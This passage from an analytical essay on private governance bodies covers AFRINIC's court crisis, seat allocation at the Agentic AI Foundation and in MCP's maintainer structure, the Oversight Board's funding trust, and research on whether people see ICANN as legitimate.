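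RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, turned down a similar request to withdraw the addresses of its Russian members. But it is a Dutch association, and Dutch authorities treat IP addresses as economic resources under European Union sanctions law. It therefore freezes the registrations of sanctioned members, which stops them from transferring their addresses. A private body can refuse a foreign government's request on grounds of neutrality, but it has to obey the law of its home state.

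### AFRINIC in the courts

Between 2013 and 2016, AFRINIC, a company in Mauritius, allocated more than six million IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles. IPv4 addresses are the older, scarcer kind, and companies trade and lease them for substantial sums. AFRINIC later accused Cloud Innovation of using the addresses in ways that did not match its stated needs, including outside Africa, and in 2021 moved to end its membership and take them back. Cloud Innovation denied any breach. Losing the addresses would have destroyed its business, and AFRINIC was both making the accusation and ruling on it.

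Cloud Innovation went to court in Mauritius and stopped AFRINIC from reclaiming the addresses. In July 2021 it also obtained an order freezing up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts, more than AFRINIC had, to secure a claim for damages. The other regional registries offered help from a joint emergency fund, and AFRINIC regained access to its money in October.

The litigation then spread to AFRINIC's elections. Court orders prevented members from replacing directors whose terms had expired, and in 2022 the board no longer had enough directors to make decisions. The chief executive left later that year, and no board existed to appoint another. In September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius put the company into receivership, under the control of a court-appointed receiver. His job was to organise an election and, in a phrase that CircleID's *Registry Under Siege* repeats, to "hold the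 ring" while the disputes continued.

Further litigation delayed that election until June 2025. According to Head Topics' *ICANN Joins Legal Action to Protect AFRINIC's Role*, some members complained that other people had cast proxy votes in their names without their knowledge. The election committee suspended the voting and later annulled it. ICANN warned the receiver that it might review whether AFRINIC still met its obligations as a registry, and Cloud Innovation announced that it would ask the court to dissolve AFRINIC. A new election in September 2025 produced a board.

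In May 2026 the court allowed ICANN to join the dissolution case. ICANN mainly argues that IP addresses do not belong to AFRINIC, so a liquidator could not distribute them as company assets. The court also ordered Cloud Innovation and its affiliates to stop publishing claims that judges had approved the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses. CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived* (2026), an opinion piece that favours AFRINIC, concedes that this order was interim and did not decide who may keep the addresses.

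The latest dispute concerns who is legally a member of AFRINIC. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the receiver asked the Mauritian registrar of companies to remove Cloud Innovation's name from AFRINIC's register. Cloud Innovation relies on a June 2025 Supreme Court order directing its addition as a member under the Companies Act. AFRINIC had maintained in May that the underlying promise concerned a different register, which records address holdings. The distinction matters because AFRINIC's bylaws give most organisations that hold addresses a vote in its elections but reserve membership under company law for its directors. When the board disappeared, AFRINIC lost almost everyone who had a member's rights under the Companies Act. A single outside company registered as a member under the Act could claim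 rights that hundreds of network operators lack.

AFRINIC is partly working again. It has a board, chaired by Adewale Adedokun, and it held a policy meeting on 18 November to discuss six proposals (APO Group, 2026). But the receiver is still in place, and CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* reports that the petition to dissolve the company returns to court in 2027.

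### What the home state and the bylaws must provide

Courts elsewhere have the same powers as those in Mauritius. A US federal judge stopped ICANN from awarding .africa for much of 2016. ICANN withstood this because it still had a working board and plenty of money, while AFRINIC lost access to its money for three months and then lost its board.

Bylaws can prevent most of that damage. They can let directors stay in office until their successors arrive, or let another group appoint temporary ones. ICANN's Empowered Community must name an interim board when it recalls the existing one. AFRINIC's bylaws should also have given the organisations that elect the board a secure status in company law, so that the company did not depend on a handful of directors. A reserve fund in another country would have paid the staff while the accounts were frozen. Independent arbitration, which RIPE NCC offers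 its members, could have given Cloud Innovation a neutral ruling before it had reason to sue, though no clause can guarantee that a member won't go to court.

The home state's law matters most when a court has to decide what the body controls. Victims of terrorism who had won damages from Iran asked US courts to seize its country-code domain, .ir, from ICANN. In 2016 an appeals court refused, partly because a forced transfer could lead other countries to abandon ICANN's root and harm people uninvolved in the case. ICANN was a party and could explain this risk, and the US government supported it. In Mauritius, ICANN gained the right to speak in the AFRINIC dissolution case only in May 2026, almost five years after the first freeze. A host state could give such bodies immunity from lawsuits, but that would have left Cloud Innovation with no remedy outside AFRINIC. A better rule would let the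 courts hear the case, require them to consider its effects on other networks, and protect the registry's records and operating funds in the meantime.

AFRINIC's crisis also exposed a gap in ICANN's 2001 policy on regional registries, which explains how to recognise a new registry but not how to remove one that has failed. In 2025 a council that advises ICANN on address policy published drafts of a replacement. The drafts set continuing requirements for every registry, including control by its members, outside audits and safeguards against capture. A registry that fell short would get a chance to correct the problem. If it did not, ICANN and the other registries could together withdraw its recognition, and it would have to hand over its records to a successor.

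Rules that let a successor take over from a failing registry would make a dispute like AFRINIC's less dangerous, since nobody could threaten a region's networks by paralysing one company. But the successor would most need the failing registry's cooperation, and a court in the registry's home country could still forbid the registry to cooperate. Keeping copies of the records abroad would therefore help more than requiring the registry to hand them over.

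### Working around the bodies

Governments that want more control over the internet have also pursued it through the UN. In December 2025 the General Assembly completed its 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, where states had argued over US control of ICANN. The Assembly made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and reaffirmed the existing definition of internet governance, which includes companies and civil society. *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), written by Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a veteran scholar of internet governance, for DENIC, the operator of Germany's .de domain, explains the compromise on the role of states. The text gives governments an important part in the forum and urges them to talk more with everyone else.

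The follow-up has taken the same approach. Some governments had long wanted their own track in the forum, but opponents feared this would turn it into a place for negotiating treaties. An expert meeting in April 2026 instead proposed a "Government Dialogue" within the existing format. The General Assembly had also declined to attach a multistakeholder advisory group to the network of UN agencies that coordinates digital policy, but the network set up a consultation group of 15 to 20 members in May 2026.

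This was a good result for supporters of the multistakeholder model, but it did little to change who makes decisions, because the forum still only hosts discussion. In CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026), the law professor Joanna Kulesza argues that states no longer need to take over private bodies because they can make rules for the internet through criminal law, national security policy and military alliances. Her main example is the new UN convention on cybercrime, whose provisions on jurisdiction and access to data affect the companies that run domain registries and networks. ICANN's community discusses much the same conduct as a matter of contracts and "abuse", with little reference to criminal law.

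Mueller reads the same period differently. *New book declaring independence in cyberspace* (2025), the Internet Governance Project's summary of his history of ICANN, maintains that private control has insulated the registries from power struggles between states. The two views are compatible if control of the list is treated separately from the duties of the companies that use it. No state has taken over the root zone since 2016, and ICANN could refuse Ukraine's request. But an EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2, now requires domain registries and registrars to collect and verify accurate data about their customers, after ICANN spent years negotiating its own policy on the subject. ICANN's contracts can add to these duties but can't excuse a company from them.

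## How do money and seats give one group control, and what limits it?

A government that wants to override a private body has to pass a law, go to court or lobby from outside, but a company can join and gain control from within. It can do this without breaking any rules, so capture can look like ordinary participation. The company can buy seats that others can't afford, or supply so much of the body's income that nobody wants to offend it. It can pay staff to write drafts and attend every meeting while volunteers drop out. If its people chair the meetings, they choose which questions come up, and if they control amendments, they can protect the rules that gave them these advantages.

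The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) combines several of these routes. It publishes its prices, so outsiders can work out what each class of member gets for its money.

### What the Agentic AI Foundation sells

An AI agent carries out tasks by using other software, such as a calendar or a database. Developers once had to build a separate connection for each pairing of agent and tool. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for these connections, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents, by February 2026.

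Anthropic gave the protocol to the AAIF, which it had founded with OpenAI, Google and others, in December 2025. The AAIF is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, and now looks after six projects.

The Agentic AI Foundation has four membership levels. It charges platinum members $350,000, gold members $200,000 and silver members between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on how many people they employ. Organisations that do not already belong to the Linux Foundation pay up to $20,000 more. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can be associate members for free, but they have no vote.

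The eight platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one director to the governing board. The charter limits platinum membership to eight, and the same eight have held the places since the launch, so the AAIF's price list marks that level as unavailable. Gold members together elect one director, and silver members elect none.

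Money alone does not explain this distribution. Between February and October 2026 the AAIF named at least 26 gold members. At list prices, they would together pay $5.2 million and the platinum members $2.8 million, yet the gold members share one vote in nine. A platinum member pays 1.75 times as much as a gold member and has 26 times the voting power. In an uncapped scheme, a gold member could pay another $150,000 for its own seat.

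The board has since gained a director from outside the technology industry. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation* announced in September 2026 that the Gates Foundation was the first philanthropy to join, and that its adviser Matt Vasey was taking a seat. The Gates Foundation is a gold member, and Zhong Wu of Shopify had represented the gold members since January. The platinum members keep eight votes, out of nine if Vasey replaces Wu or ten if he joins him.

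The appointment of a philanthropic director affects whether the AAIF counts as a multistakeholder body, because until then only companies had directors, which made it an industry consortium. Companies still share little authority, since they hold at least eight votes and the philanthropic director holds one. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 members in October, and its newest associates included the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Mozilla Corporation, neither of which can vote.

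### The same seats at two sister foundations

The Linux Foundation hosts other funds with the same kind of paid membership. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) looks after Kubernetes, software for running programs across many computers, and the PyTorch Foundation looks after a toolkit for building AI models. Bucknall and colleagues compared both foundations' charters with the AAIF's. The last two rows below show the result of applying each set of rules to a membership like the AAIF's, with eight platinum members, 26 gold and at least 30 silver.

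| Governing board | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 1 seat each, at most 8 members | 1 seat each | 1 seat each |
| Gold | 1 seat in all | 1 per 5 members, up to 3 | 1 per 3 members |
| Silver | None | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 |
| Others | None | 4: the chairs of the technical committee and the users' board, and 2 elected developers | 2: one for associate members, one from the technical council |
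| Total seats for such a membership | 9 | 18 | 21 |
| Platinum share of the vote | 89% | 44% | 38% |

The comparison makes the CNCF look slightly better than it is. The CNCF does not cap platinum members, and everyone else can hold at most ten seats, so 11 platinum members are enough for a majority. A rich industry could buy control of the CNCF's board this way, but the AAIF's cap prevents it. That cap also protects the first eight companies from being outvoted by later arrivals, whether those are rivals seeking control or users seeking a voice.

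The three foundations differ even more in how they fill the committees that oversee technical work.

| Technical committee | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 1 seat each | None by right | 1 seat each |
| Gold | None | None by right | 1 per 3 members |
| Silver | None | None by right | None |
| Others | None | 11 in all: 6 elected by the board, 2 by users, 1 by project maintainers, 2 by the committee itself | 1 per participating project |

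Under the CNCF's (2015) founding charter, as amended in December 2023, the governing board handles money and marketing and leaves technical decisions to the Technical Oversight Committee. Paying members still have a lot of influence over the committee, because the board elects six of its 11 members. But no more than two committee members may work for the same group of companies. If a job change or an election brings in a third, the three decide who steps down, or draw lots if they can't agree. Committee members serve two-year terms, and two thirds of the other members can vote to remove one.

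The CNCF also lets organisations that use its software without selling it elect two members of the technical committee and have their own advisory board. The board can't give orders, but a majority of its members can put an issue on the technical committee's agenda, which makes it harder for the committee to avoid discussing users' problems.

Platinum members have had more say than others over the AAIF's agenda. The board set up seven working groups, on subjects such as security and agents that make purchases, to draft proposals for the board and the technical committee. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), written by the board's chair, who works for AWS, presents these groups as evidence of openness because members at every level may take part. The groups are more open than the board, but by Nalley's account platinum and gold members chaired them all, and the groups' proposals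 went to a technical committee on which only platinum members sat. Under the current price list, silver members may chair a group too. Anyone may watch the technical committee's meetings, so outsiders can at least see how it treats a proposal.

The AAIF's charter also gives a veto to each platinum member that contributed a founding project, for a three-year "startup period". During that time, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto amendments to the charter, new rules and policies, additional projects and any increase in the platinum cap. If the other eight directors all voted to give silver members a seat, Block could stop them by itself. Bucknall and colleagues found no such period in the other funds they examined.

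A temporary veto is a reasonable concession to persuade a company to hand over something valuable. Anthropic might not have handed over MCP if a new board could have rewritten the terms a month later. The veto should lapse around the end of 2028. That alone will not give other members more power, because the eight platinum members will still hold nearly all the votes and decide whether to admit a ninth.

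### Who controls the protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's own hierarchy of volunteers and company engineers writes the protocol, not the AAIF's board. Under the project's published rules, maintainers look after particular areas, six core maintainers decide the direction of the specification, and two lead maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. The project's *Contributor Ladder* describes the lead role as "held for life", with no way to work up to it.

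Both leads, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April that Delimarsky had been promoted and that Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer, had become a core maintainer. Leads are appointed for life, but their terms can end early. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's inventors, is no longer a lead. The power to choose a successor matters more than the length of a lead's term. When one lead leaves, the remaining lead chooses the next, and the core maintainers choose only if no lead remains.

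Only the leads can propose a change to these rules. Two thirds of the core maintainers must then approve it, as must a company linked to the Linux Foundation. In practice, a change needs the support of four of the six core maintainers. If the two leads also count as part of the group, it needs six of eight votes, two of which the leads would supply. Three core maintainers can therefore block an amendment. But the leads may appoint more core maintainers directly, so they could in principle add supporters until they had the votes. They would have to do so in public, since the project records its votes and expects the leads to explain themselves.

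But the core maintainers can't start a reform. If all six wanted fixed terms for the leads, they would have to wait for a lead to propose it. Soria Parra (2025) defended this arrangement in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, a proposal dated 5 December, four days before the AAIF's launch. He argued that letting any maintainer propose amendments could make the project's governance unstable, and that electing new leads would be slow and disruptive when the project needed continuity. He also rejected a 30-day comment period as excessive and chose five days.

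The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's main safeguard against capture is that seats belong to individuals, a rule it adopted in 2025 partly to keep any one organisation from taking over. A company therefore cannot replace an engineer who votes against its wishes, or claim the seat when that engineer leaves. But most members work for a company with a stake in the result, and a company can gain a vote by hiring someone who has one. The IETF also treats participants as individuals, but it caps the number from one employer on its Nominating Committee. MCP has no such cap at the top. It does address the problem at a lower level, by requiring that whoever settles a dispute inside a working group share no employer with the parties.

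MCP and the AAIF also share leaders. Bucknall and colleagues found that one of MCP's leads chaired the AAIF's technical committee and that a core maintainer was its co-chair. Nick Cooper of OpenAI, another core maintainer, sat on both the technical committee and the governing board. Bucknall and colleagues worry that a lead could favour an employer's products or delay a security measure the employer found inconvenient, and that nobody outside could remove the person responsible. They don't claim that anyone has abused these positions.

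### Does a fast-growing project need concentrated control?

Supporters of the arrangement argue that a protocol spreading this quickly needs a few people who understand the whole design. A larger committee might accept every member's favourite feature and produce something as unwieldy as OSI. A small team can also fix a security problem without first persuading hundreds of companies.

MCP's record gives this some support. In January 2026 the project released MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool show a dashboard or form inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic worked on it together, and ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all adopted it. Nalley credits the AAIF's neutral structure. The IETF's AI Preferences group, which is far more open, has been much slower. But OpenAI and Anthropic both gained from MCP Apps, whereas in the IETF group one side or the other expects to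 lose from almost any signal about AI answers. So we can't tell from this how MCP's leaders would handle a dispute in which their employers stood to lose.

The evidence on security is less reassuring. In April 2026 the firm OX Security disclosed that MCP's official toolkits pass a command from a configuration file to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can alter the file may be able to run code on the machine. One proposed remedy was to launch only servers that had published a verified manifest. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes configuration files are trustworthy, and that developers of the applications using it are responsible for safeguards. Anthropic had a serious reason to refuse, since the fix would have broken the way every existing local server launches. Still, a small leadership with the power to impose a security fix declined to, and the users who bear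 the risk had no seat from which to argue for it.

Bucknall and colleagues also note that, apart from the AAIF's startup period, no part of the structure has an end date. If the need for control comes from rapid growth, the special powers could expire when growth slows. A coherent design also doesn't require leaders whom nobody can remove. PyTorch has a lead maintainer with final authority too, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can dismiss that person. Kubernetes has grown very large under a seven-member steering committee, which active contributors elect for two-year terms. The need for coherence justifies a small technical team, but it is a weak argument for lifetime tenure or for letting only the leads propose amendments.

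Anyone unhappy with MCP may copy the code and start a rival. But tens of thousands of servers already use the protocol, so a rival would need large companies behind it, and the most likely backers already have seats at the AAIF. The threat of a rival therefore constrains MCP's leaders less than it would in a young project with few users.

### Open doors at the IETF

Removing the fees and reserved seats would not make influence equal. The IETF has neither, yet the most influential tenth of its contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of its drafts from 2010 to 2019, according to an analysis cited by Bucknall and colleagues.

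Some of this gap is harmless, because writing a protocol takes years of experience and people who are good at it get asked to do it again. The figure counts individuals, so it does not show how many of the busiest authors share an employer. But companies do pay engineers to work on IETF standards full time, and contributors from a handful of firms have proposed many of the key protocols. Critics also blame how IETF participants treat one another. Bucknall and colleagues quote a study by Corinne Cath that describes "confrontational working practices" that keep non-profit groups out.

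Rough consensus and the IETF's employer limits stop a company from getting its way just by sending more people. But no rule limits how many drafts a company's employees write, and whoever writes a draft chooses the starting text that others must object to if they want changes.

To object, an organization also needs someone taking part. The AI Preferences group has been meeting for almost two years, with calls and mailing-list debates between its formal sessions. A company with a crawler can make this part of an engineer's job, but a small non-profit has to pay for it out of its grants and give up following other groups. Open Future has still managed to co-edit the group's draft, but few campaign groups could do this in several working groups at once.

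Chamber voting solves part of this problem because extra staff do not give a company extra votes. Another remedy is to fund people who can't afford to attend. The Gates Foundation is sponsoring the first MCP developers' summit in Africa, in Nairobi, and will help people from across the continent get there. This may widen the group of people who write proposals, but not the group that decides on them. The funding also depends on a sponsor whose interests may change.

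### Meta's Oversight Board and its trust

Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The board's outside experts make binding rulings on individual posts and recommend changes to Meta's policies. The board is not a multistakeholder body, because a single company created it and agreed to its powers, but it is the best-known attempt to have a company pay for outside review without controlling the reviewers.

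Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust. Meta can't take back money already in the trust, so the board can rule against the company and still pay its staff. In April 2025, for example, the board rebuked Meta for having "hastily" ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on contentious subjects.

The trust does not oblige Meta to make the next payment. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. In spring 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut its funding significantly that year, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might then stop funding the board. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs.

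On 28 May the board announced a further $13 million. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza wrote that the money would secure operations through 2028 and that Meta would keep referring difficult cases. At the rate Meta promised in 2024, $13 million would last about five months, so the board must also be relying on money already in the trust, lower spending or both. The trust has given the board time, which probably helps explain why the two sides were negotiating over the years after 2028 and not over an immediate closure.

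A larger gift could have funded it permanently. If investments earn 4% a year after inflation, a body that spends $30 million a year needs an endowment of about $750 million to continue indefinitely. Meta could afford that, but a company that wants some influence over its overseer has little reason to pay the full amount at the start. Founders of a new body have the most leverage to secure an endowment before it opens, while the company still wants credit for creating it.

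Even a full endowment would not have protected the board's authority. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme and new rules on immigration and gender without consulting the board, whose co-chair called the changes a surprise. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* notes that the board has made more than 300 recommendations and that Meta has implemented 75% of them. That percentage counts a small change to a notification the same as a reversal of policy, and it leaves out decisions Meta made without consulting the board.

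More funders would reduce the board's dependence on Meta. Platformer reported that one option under discussion in the spring was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other technology companies. The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to AI developers from October, may be a sign that the board is looking for new work in that industry. If five companies each paid a fifth of the costs, losing one would hurt the board but not close it. The AAIF already has this protection, since at list prices no member can supply more than about 4% of its dues. Its concentration of power comes from how it allocates seats, so varied funding prevents dependence on one funder but not control through seats.

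The board has continued to make public statements while its future is uncertain. On 20 October its co-chairs published one on election integrity, prompted by Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and by elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board (2026)).

### Should civil society stay or leave?

Soon after Meta's policy changes of January 2025, the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, a group of more than 250 campaign and fact-checking organisations, urged the whole Oversight Board to resign. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* quotes the coalition's argument that real accountability "cannot exist within a system designed to suppress it". On this view, members who stay lend their reputations to a company that ignores them. The board stayed, and its co-chairs replied that it would review the new policies, issue binding decisions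 and make recommendations that Meta had to answer.

Civil-society members of other bodies have chosen to leave instead. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) brings internet companies together with human-rights groups, academics and investors. Its company members commit to principles on free expression and privacy, and independent assessors check how well they follow them. The EFF resigned from GNI in October 2013, a few months after the Snowden disclosures. It concluded that secrecy rules prevented the companies from telling their partners what the government had required of them, so it was no longer willing to sign joint statements.

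Access Now, another digital-rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. Technology companies had founded the partnership in 2016 to develop good practice for AI with researchers and non-profits. Access Now had not seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. It was also campaigning to ban facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and a body that worked by agreement with technology companies was unlikely to endorse a ban.

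The EFF and Access Now gave up access when they left, but little formal power, because neither had a vote that could stop a company from doing something. As a GNI member, the EFF could question companies in private and see something of how they handled governments' demands, although secrecy had made that information less valuable. After leaving, it had to rely on lawsuits, leaks and published reports, all of which it already used well. Access Now gave up a chance to influence the partnership's recommendations, which no company had to follow.

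Neither departure closed the body concerned. GNI still holds large meetings on AI policy. *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a two-day gathering of about 500 participants that GNI helped to organise in New Delhi in February 2026, the same week as an international AI summit. The gathering aimed partly to include groups from poorer countries, which earlier summits had largely overlooked. A group that left GNI in protest would miss such chances to meet officials and companies, although it could still attend many of the same events by invitation.

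Civil-society groups lose much more influence by resigning where their sector can block decisions. Suppose a body uses chamber voting like the FSC's, and its civil-society chamber has ten organisations with equal votes. Six oppose a motion that the companies want and four support it, so the motion fails. If three of the six have already resigned in protest, the chamber supports the same motion by four votes to three, and it passes with civil society's formal consent. The groups most likely to resign over a principle are often the ones whose votes the chamber most needs. A quorum would give some protection, since the few remaining members of an almost empty chamber could not make decisions for it, but the FSC drops its quorum on a second ballot.

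## Why should outsiders accept the authority of a private body?

Most of the people affected by a private body's decisions cannot vote, appeal or resign as its members can. The price a small charity pays for its .org address depends on a contract that ICANN wrote without the charity's involvement. A villager beside a certified forest lives with logging rules that FSC members adopted. Such people may reasonably ask why these organisations should decide anything for them.

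Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish two meanings of "legitimacy" in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it does. The two can differ, because a captured body may persuade everyone that it is fair, and a well-run one may be too obscure for most people to have a view of it. Surveys of public opinion therefore can't show that a body has the right to rule, though they help predict whether people will follow its rules.

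### Participation, results and fair process

In 1999 the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished legitimacy based on participation from legitimacy based on results. In the first case, decisions bind people when they reflect those people's will, expressed through a process they can influence, and in the second, when they effectively serve interests those people share.

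The argument from participation is hard to apply to a global private body. Scharpf thought that outvoted minorities accept majority rule only where people share a strong common identity, and the world's internet users do not. The argument from results needs only a common interest. It suits ICANN's core task because everyone gains if each domain name leads to one place. It is much weaker for the IETF's AI Preferences group, where publishers and AI developers disagree about what a good result would be.

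Vivien Schmidt, another scholar of the European Union, later added the quality of the process between participation and results, meaning whether it is open, honest, competent and accountable. In her view, a good process can't make up for missing participation or poor results, but a secretive or corrupt one discredits both. Private bodies often defend themselves by pointing to open mailing lists and published minutes. If Schmidt is right, these practices remove an objection to a body's authority but don't give outsiders a reason to accept it.

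### A standard for institutions without an electorate

Buchanan and Keohane had treaty-based institutions such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) in mind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some benefits, such as stable trade rules, depend on many parties supporting the same institution.
2. The institution can provide them only if the parties treat its rules as binding without first judging each rule on its merits.
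3. People disagree deeply about justice, so they would never agree on an institution if each insisted on one that was fully just.
4. They therefore need a less demanding moral standard that people with different views can share.

Under one proposed standard, a legitimate institution must not persistently violate the least controversial human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a much better alternative is within reach. It must also not depart grossly from its own procedures and goals. Failing one of these conditions creates only a presumption against legitimacy, so an institution that fails one might still be legitimate if it protected basic rights and the alternatives were worse.

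Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require an institution to publish what its critics need to know, and to let them challenge whom it answers to and the standards it is judged by. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. Campaigners and scholars have to collect and interpret the information, so an institution's legitimacy depends partly on capable critics.

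The Model Context Protocol project meets only half of this requirement. It publishes its rules and votes, but only its lead maintainers can propose changes to the rules. ICANN's board weakened its claim to legitimacy when it paused the outside reviews of its accountability.

Private bodies have more trouble meeting another part of the standard, the continuing consent of democratic states. The FSC even excludes governments from formal participation. Companies may consent to a private body's rules by signing contracts, but that consent carries little weight when refusing would mean a serious loss, as it would for a company that wants to run a top-level domain. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar point about weak states in the WTO. A body that controls a chokepoint therefore can't rely much on consent, and needs other grounds for its authority more than the W3C does.

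One reason to accept a private body's authority is that the realistic alternative is worse. *The crucial and contested global public good* finds ICANN's form of governance preferable to an intergovernmental one on transparency. If so, outsiders can check ICANN more easily than they could check a UN agency doing the same job. That is an advantage, but it doesn't show that ICANN makes better decisions.

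### How a certification scheme earns acceptance

States have authority over their territory, and intergovernmental organisations derive theirs from states. A certification scheme has neither source of authority, so it needs the acceptance of the people it is meant to govern. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2011) argues that what counts as legitimate depends on those people and on the wider norms of the field, and that non-state bodies face stricter democratic demands as a result.

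In a 2007 paper, reprinted in the Munk School of Global Affairs' *Munk Monitor* (2011), Bernstein and Benjamin Cashore explained how a scheme might win acceptance. They start from the problem that a scheme with costly rules can't last if every firm keeps recalculating whether to stay. Firms and campaigners must come to treat the scheme as the proper place to settle their disputes, even when they lose.

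They expect this to happen in three phases. In the first, the firms that join already come close to meeting the standard, so joining costs them little. In the second, the scheme needs firms that are further from meeting it. These firms want easier rules, while campaigners who have seen the first firms comply want stricter ones. Many schemes stall here or face rivals with easier rules, but the two sides may learn from each other. For example, most leading environmental groups at first opposed certifying timber from plantations, until long discussions persuaded some activists that fast-growing plantations could reduce logging elsewhere. In the third phase, members still fight over the rules but accept that the scheme should make them.

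Bernstein and Cashore drew on more than 230 interviews, mostly about forestry, but they offered the phases as a framework and did not test it. They thought no scheme had fully reached the third phase. The disputes described earlier suggest how one might recognise that phase. The EFF resigned from the W3C over the copy-protection standard, so its acceptance of the W3C's authority had limits. After FSC members voted down compulsory tracing of wood in 2022, a weaker version of the proposal went to the next assembly. Returning to the assembly in this way is closer to the third phase.

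Bernstein and Cashore's framework explains how a scheme gains authority better than it explains whether the scheme deserves it. They deliberately leave the criteria for legitimacy to the community that accepts the scheme. A label that firms, retailers and campaign groups all accept may still be unfair to forest workers whom none of them consulted.

### What people think of ICANN

*Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021) provides the best evidence on beliefs about a private multistakeholder body. Between October 2018 and July 2019, Jongen, Scholte and their colleagues interviewed 467 insiders (ICANN's directors, staff and regular participants in its policy work) and 62 informed outsiders, who work on internet governance but not in ICANN. All rated their confidence in "the current workings of ICANN overall" from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). A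 parallel survey asked a similar question of 860 political and social leaders in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa, the United States and international organisations.

| Group | Interviewed | Response rate | Average confidence in ICANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | 30 | 100% | 3.00 out of 4 |
| Staff | 132 | 73% | 3.11 out of 4 |
| Other participants | 305 | 41% | 2.45 out of 4 |
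| Informed outsiders | 62 | 34% | 2.18 out of 4 |
| Leaders in general | 860 | 32% | 1.70 out of 3 |

Confidence falls with distance from the centre of ICANN, at least as far as the informed outsiders. The leaders answered on a shorter scale with different wording, so their answers are hard to compare with the others. As a share of the maximum, they gave ICANN about 57%, slightly more than the informed outsiders' 55%. The larger difference is in awareness, since half of the leaders did not know or did not answer. Those who did answer ranked ICANN fifth of 14 global institutions, just ahead of the World Bank and the WTO. The FSC scored 1.6 and the Kimberley Process 1.4.

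Insiders' confidence in ICANN hardly depends on how much formal power their group has. Participants from governments, which can only advise, averaged 2.58, while those from the companies that run and sell domain names, which can block policies, averaged 2.45, and those from civil society averaged 2.39. Participants from poorer regions were, if anything, more confident than those from richer ones. But leaders outside ICANN gave it an average of less than 1.3 out of 3 in the Philippines and South Africa, compared with 1.93 in the United States. ICANN has spent heavily since 2012 on helping people from underrepresented regions attend its meetings, and Jongen and Scholte suggest that this may have won over the people it reached. Another possible explanation is that people who distrust ICANN rarely attend.

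### Which features go with confidence

*Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022), a later analysis of the 467 insiders, tested whether those who saw unequal influence in ICANN trusted it less. Nearly all the insiders saw some inequality. Only 7% thought fluent English speakers had no advantage, and only 5% thought the same of people from richer countries. Smaller majorities saw advantages for men, older people and white people.

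Of these perceptions, only the gap between richer and poorer countries had a measurable link with confidence. With other factors held constant, each step up the four-point scale of perceived inequality went with 37% lower odds of reporting higher confidence. Satisfaction with ICANN's accountability had a much stronger link, with each step up multiplying the odds by about 3.6. The multiplier was 1.8 for satisfaction with its work on the internet's technical stability and 1.2 for a belief that one benefited personally.

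Before raising inequality, the interviewers also asked people to explain their level of confidence, and fewer than 5% of the answers mentioned any of the five gaps. Jongen and Scholte conclude that insiders sympathise with greater equality but are unlikely to insist on it. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, Jongen and Scholte (2023) add that many, but not all, features of ICANN's purpose, procedures and performance are associated with confidence, and that personal and social circumstances matter too.

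These links don't show what causes confidence, since people who already trust ICANN may rate its accountability highly for that reason. The analysis may also have missed a link with inequality, because the test of how much people minded the gaps covered only 147 respondents, too few to detect a modest effect reliably.

The choice of respondents matters more. To count as a regular participant, a person had to attend at least three of nine main meetings between October 2015 and June 2018. This left out people who came once and gave up, and those who could never afford to come. Of the 467 insiders, 120 were white men over 40 from richer countries with advanced English, while only five differed from them on all five counts. One respondent had stopped taking part after experiencing sexual intimidation, and others who left for such reasons before their third meeting would not appear in the data.

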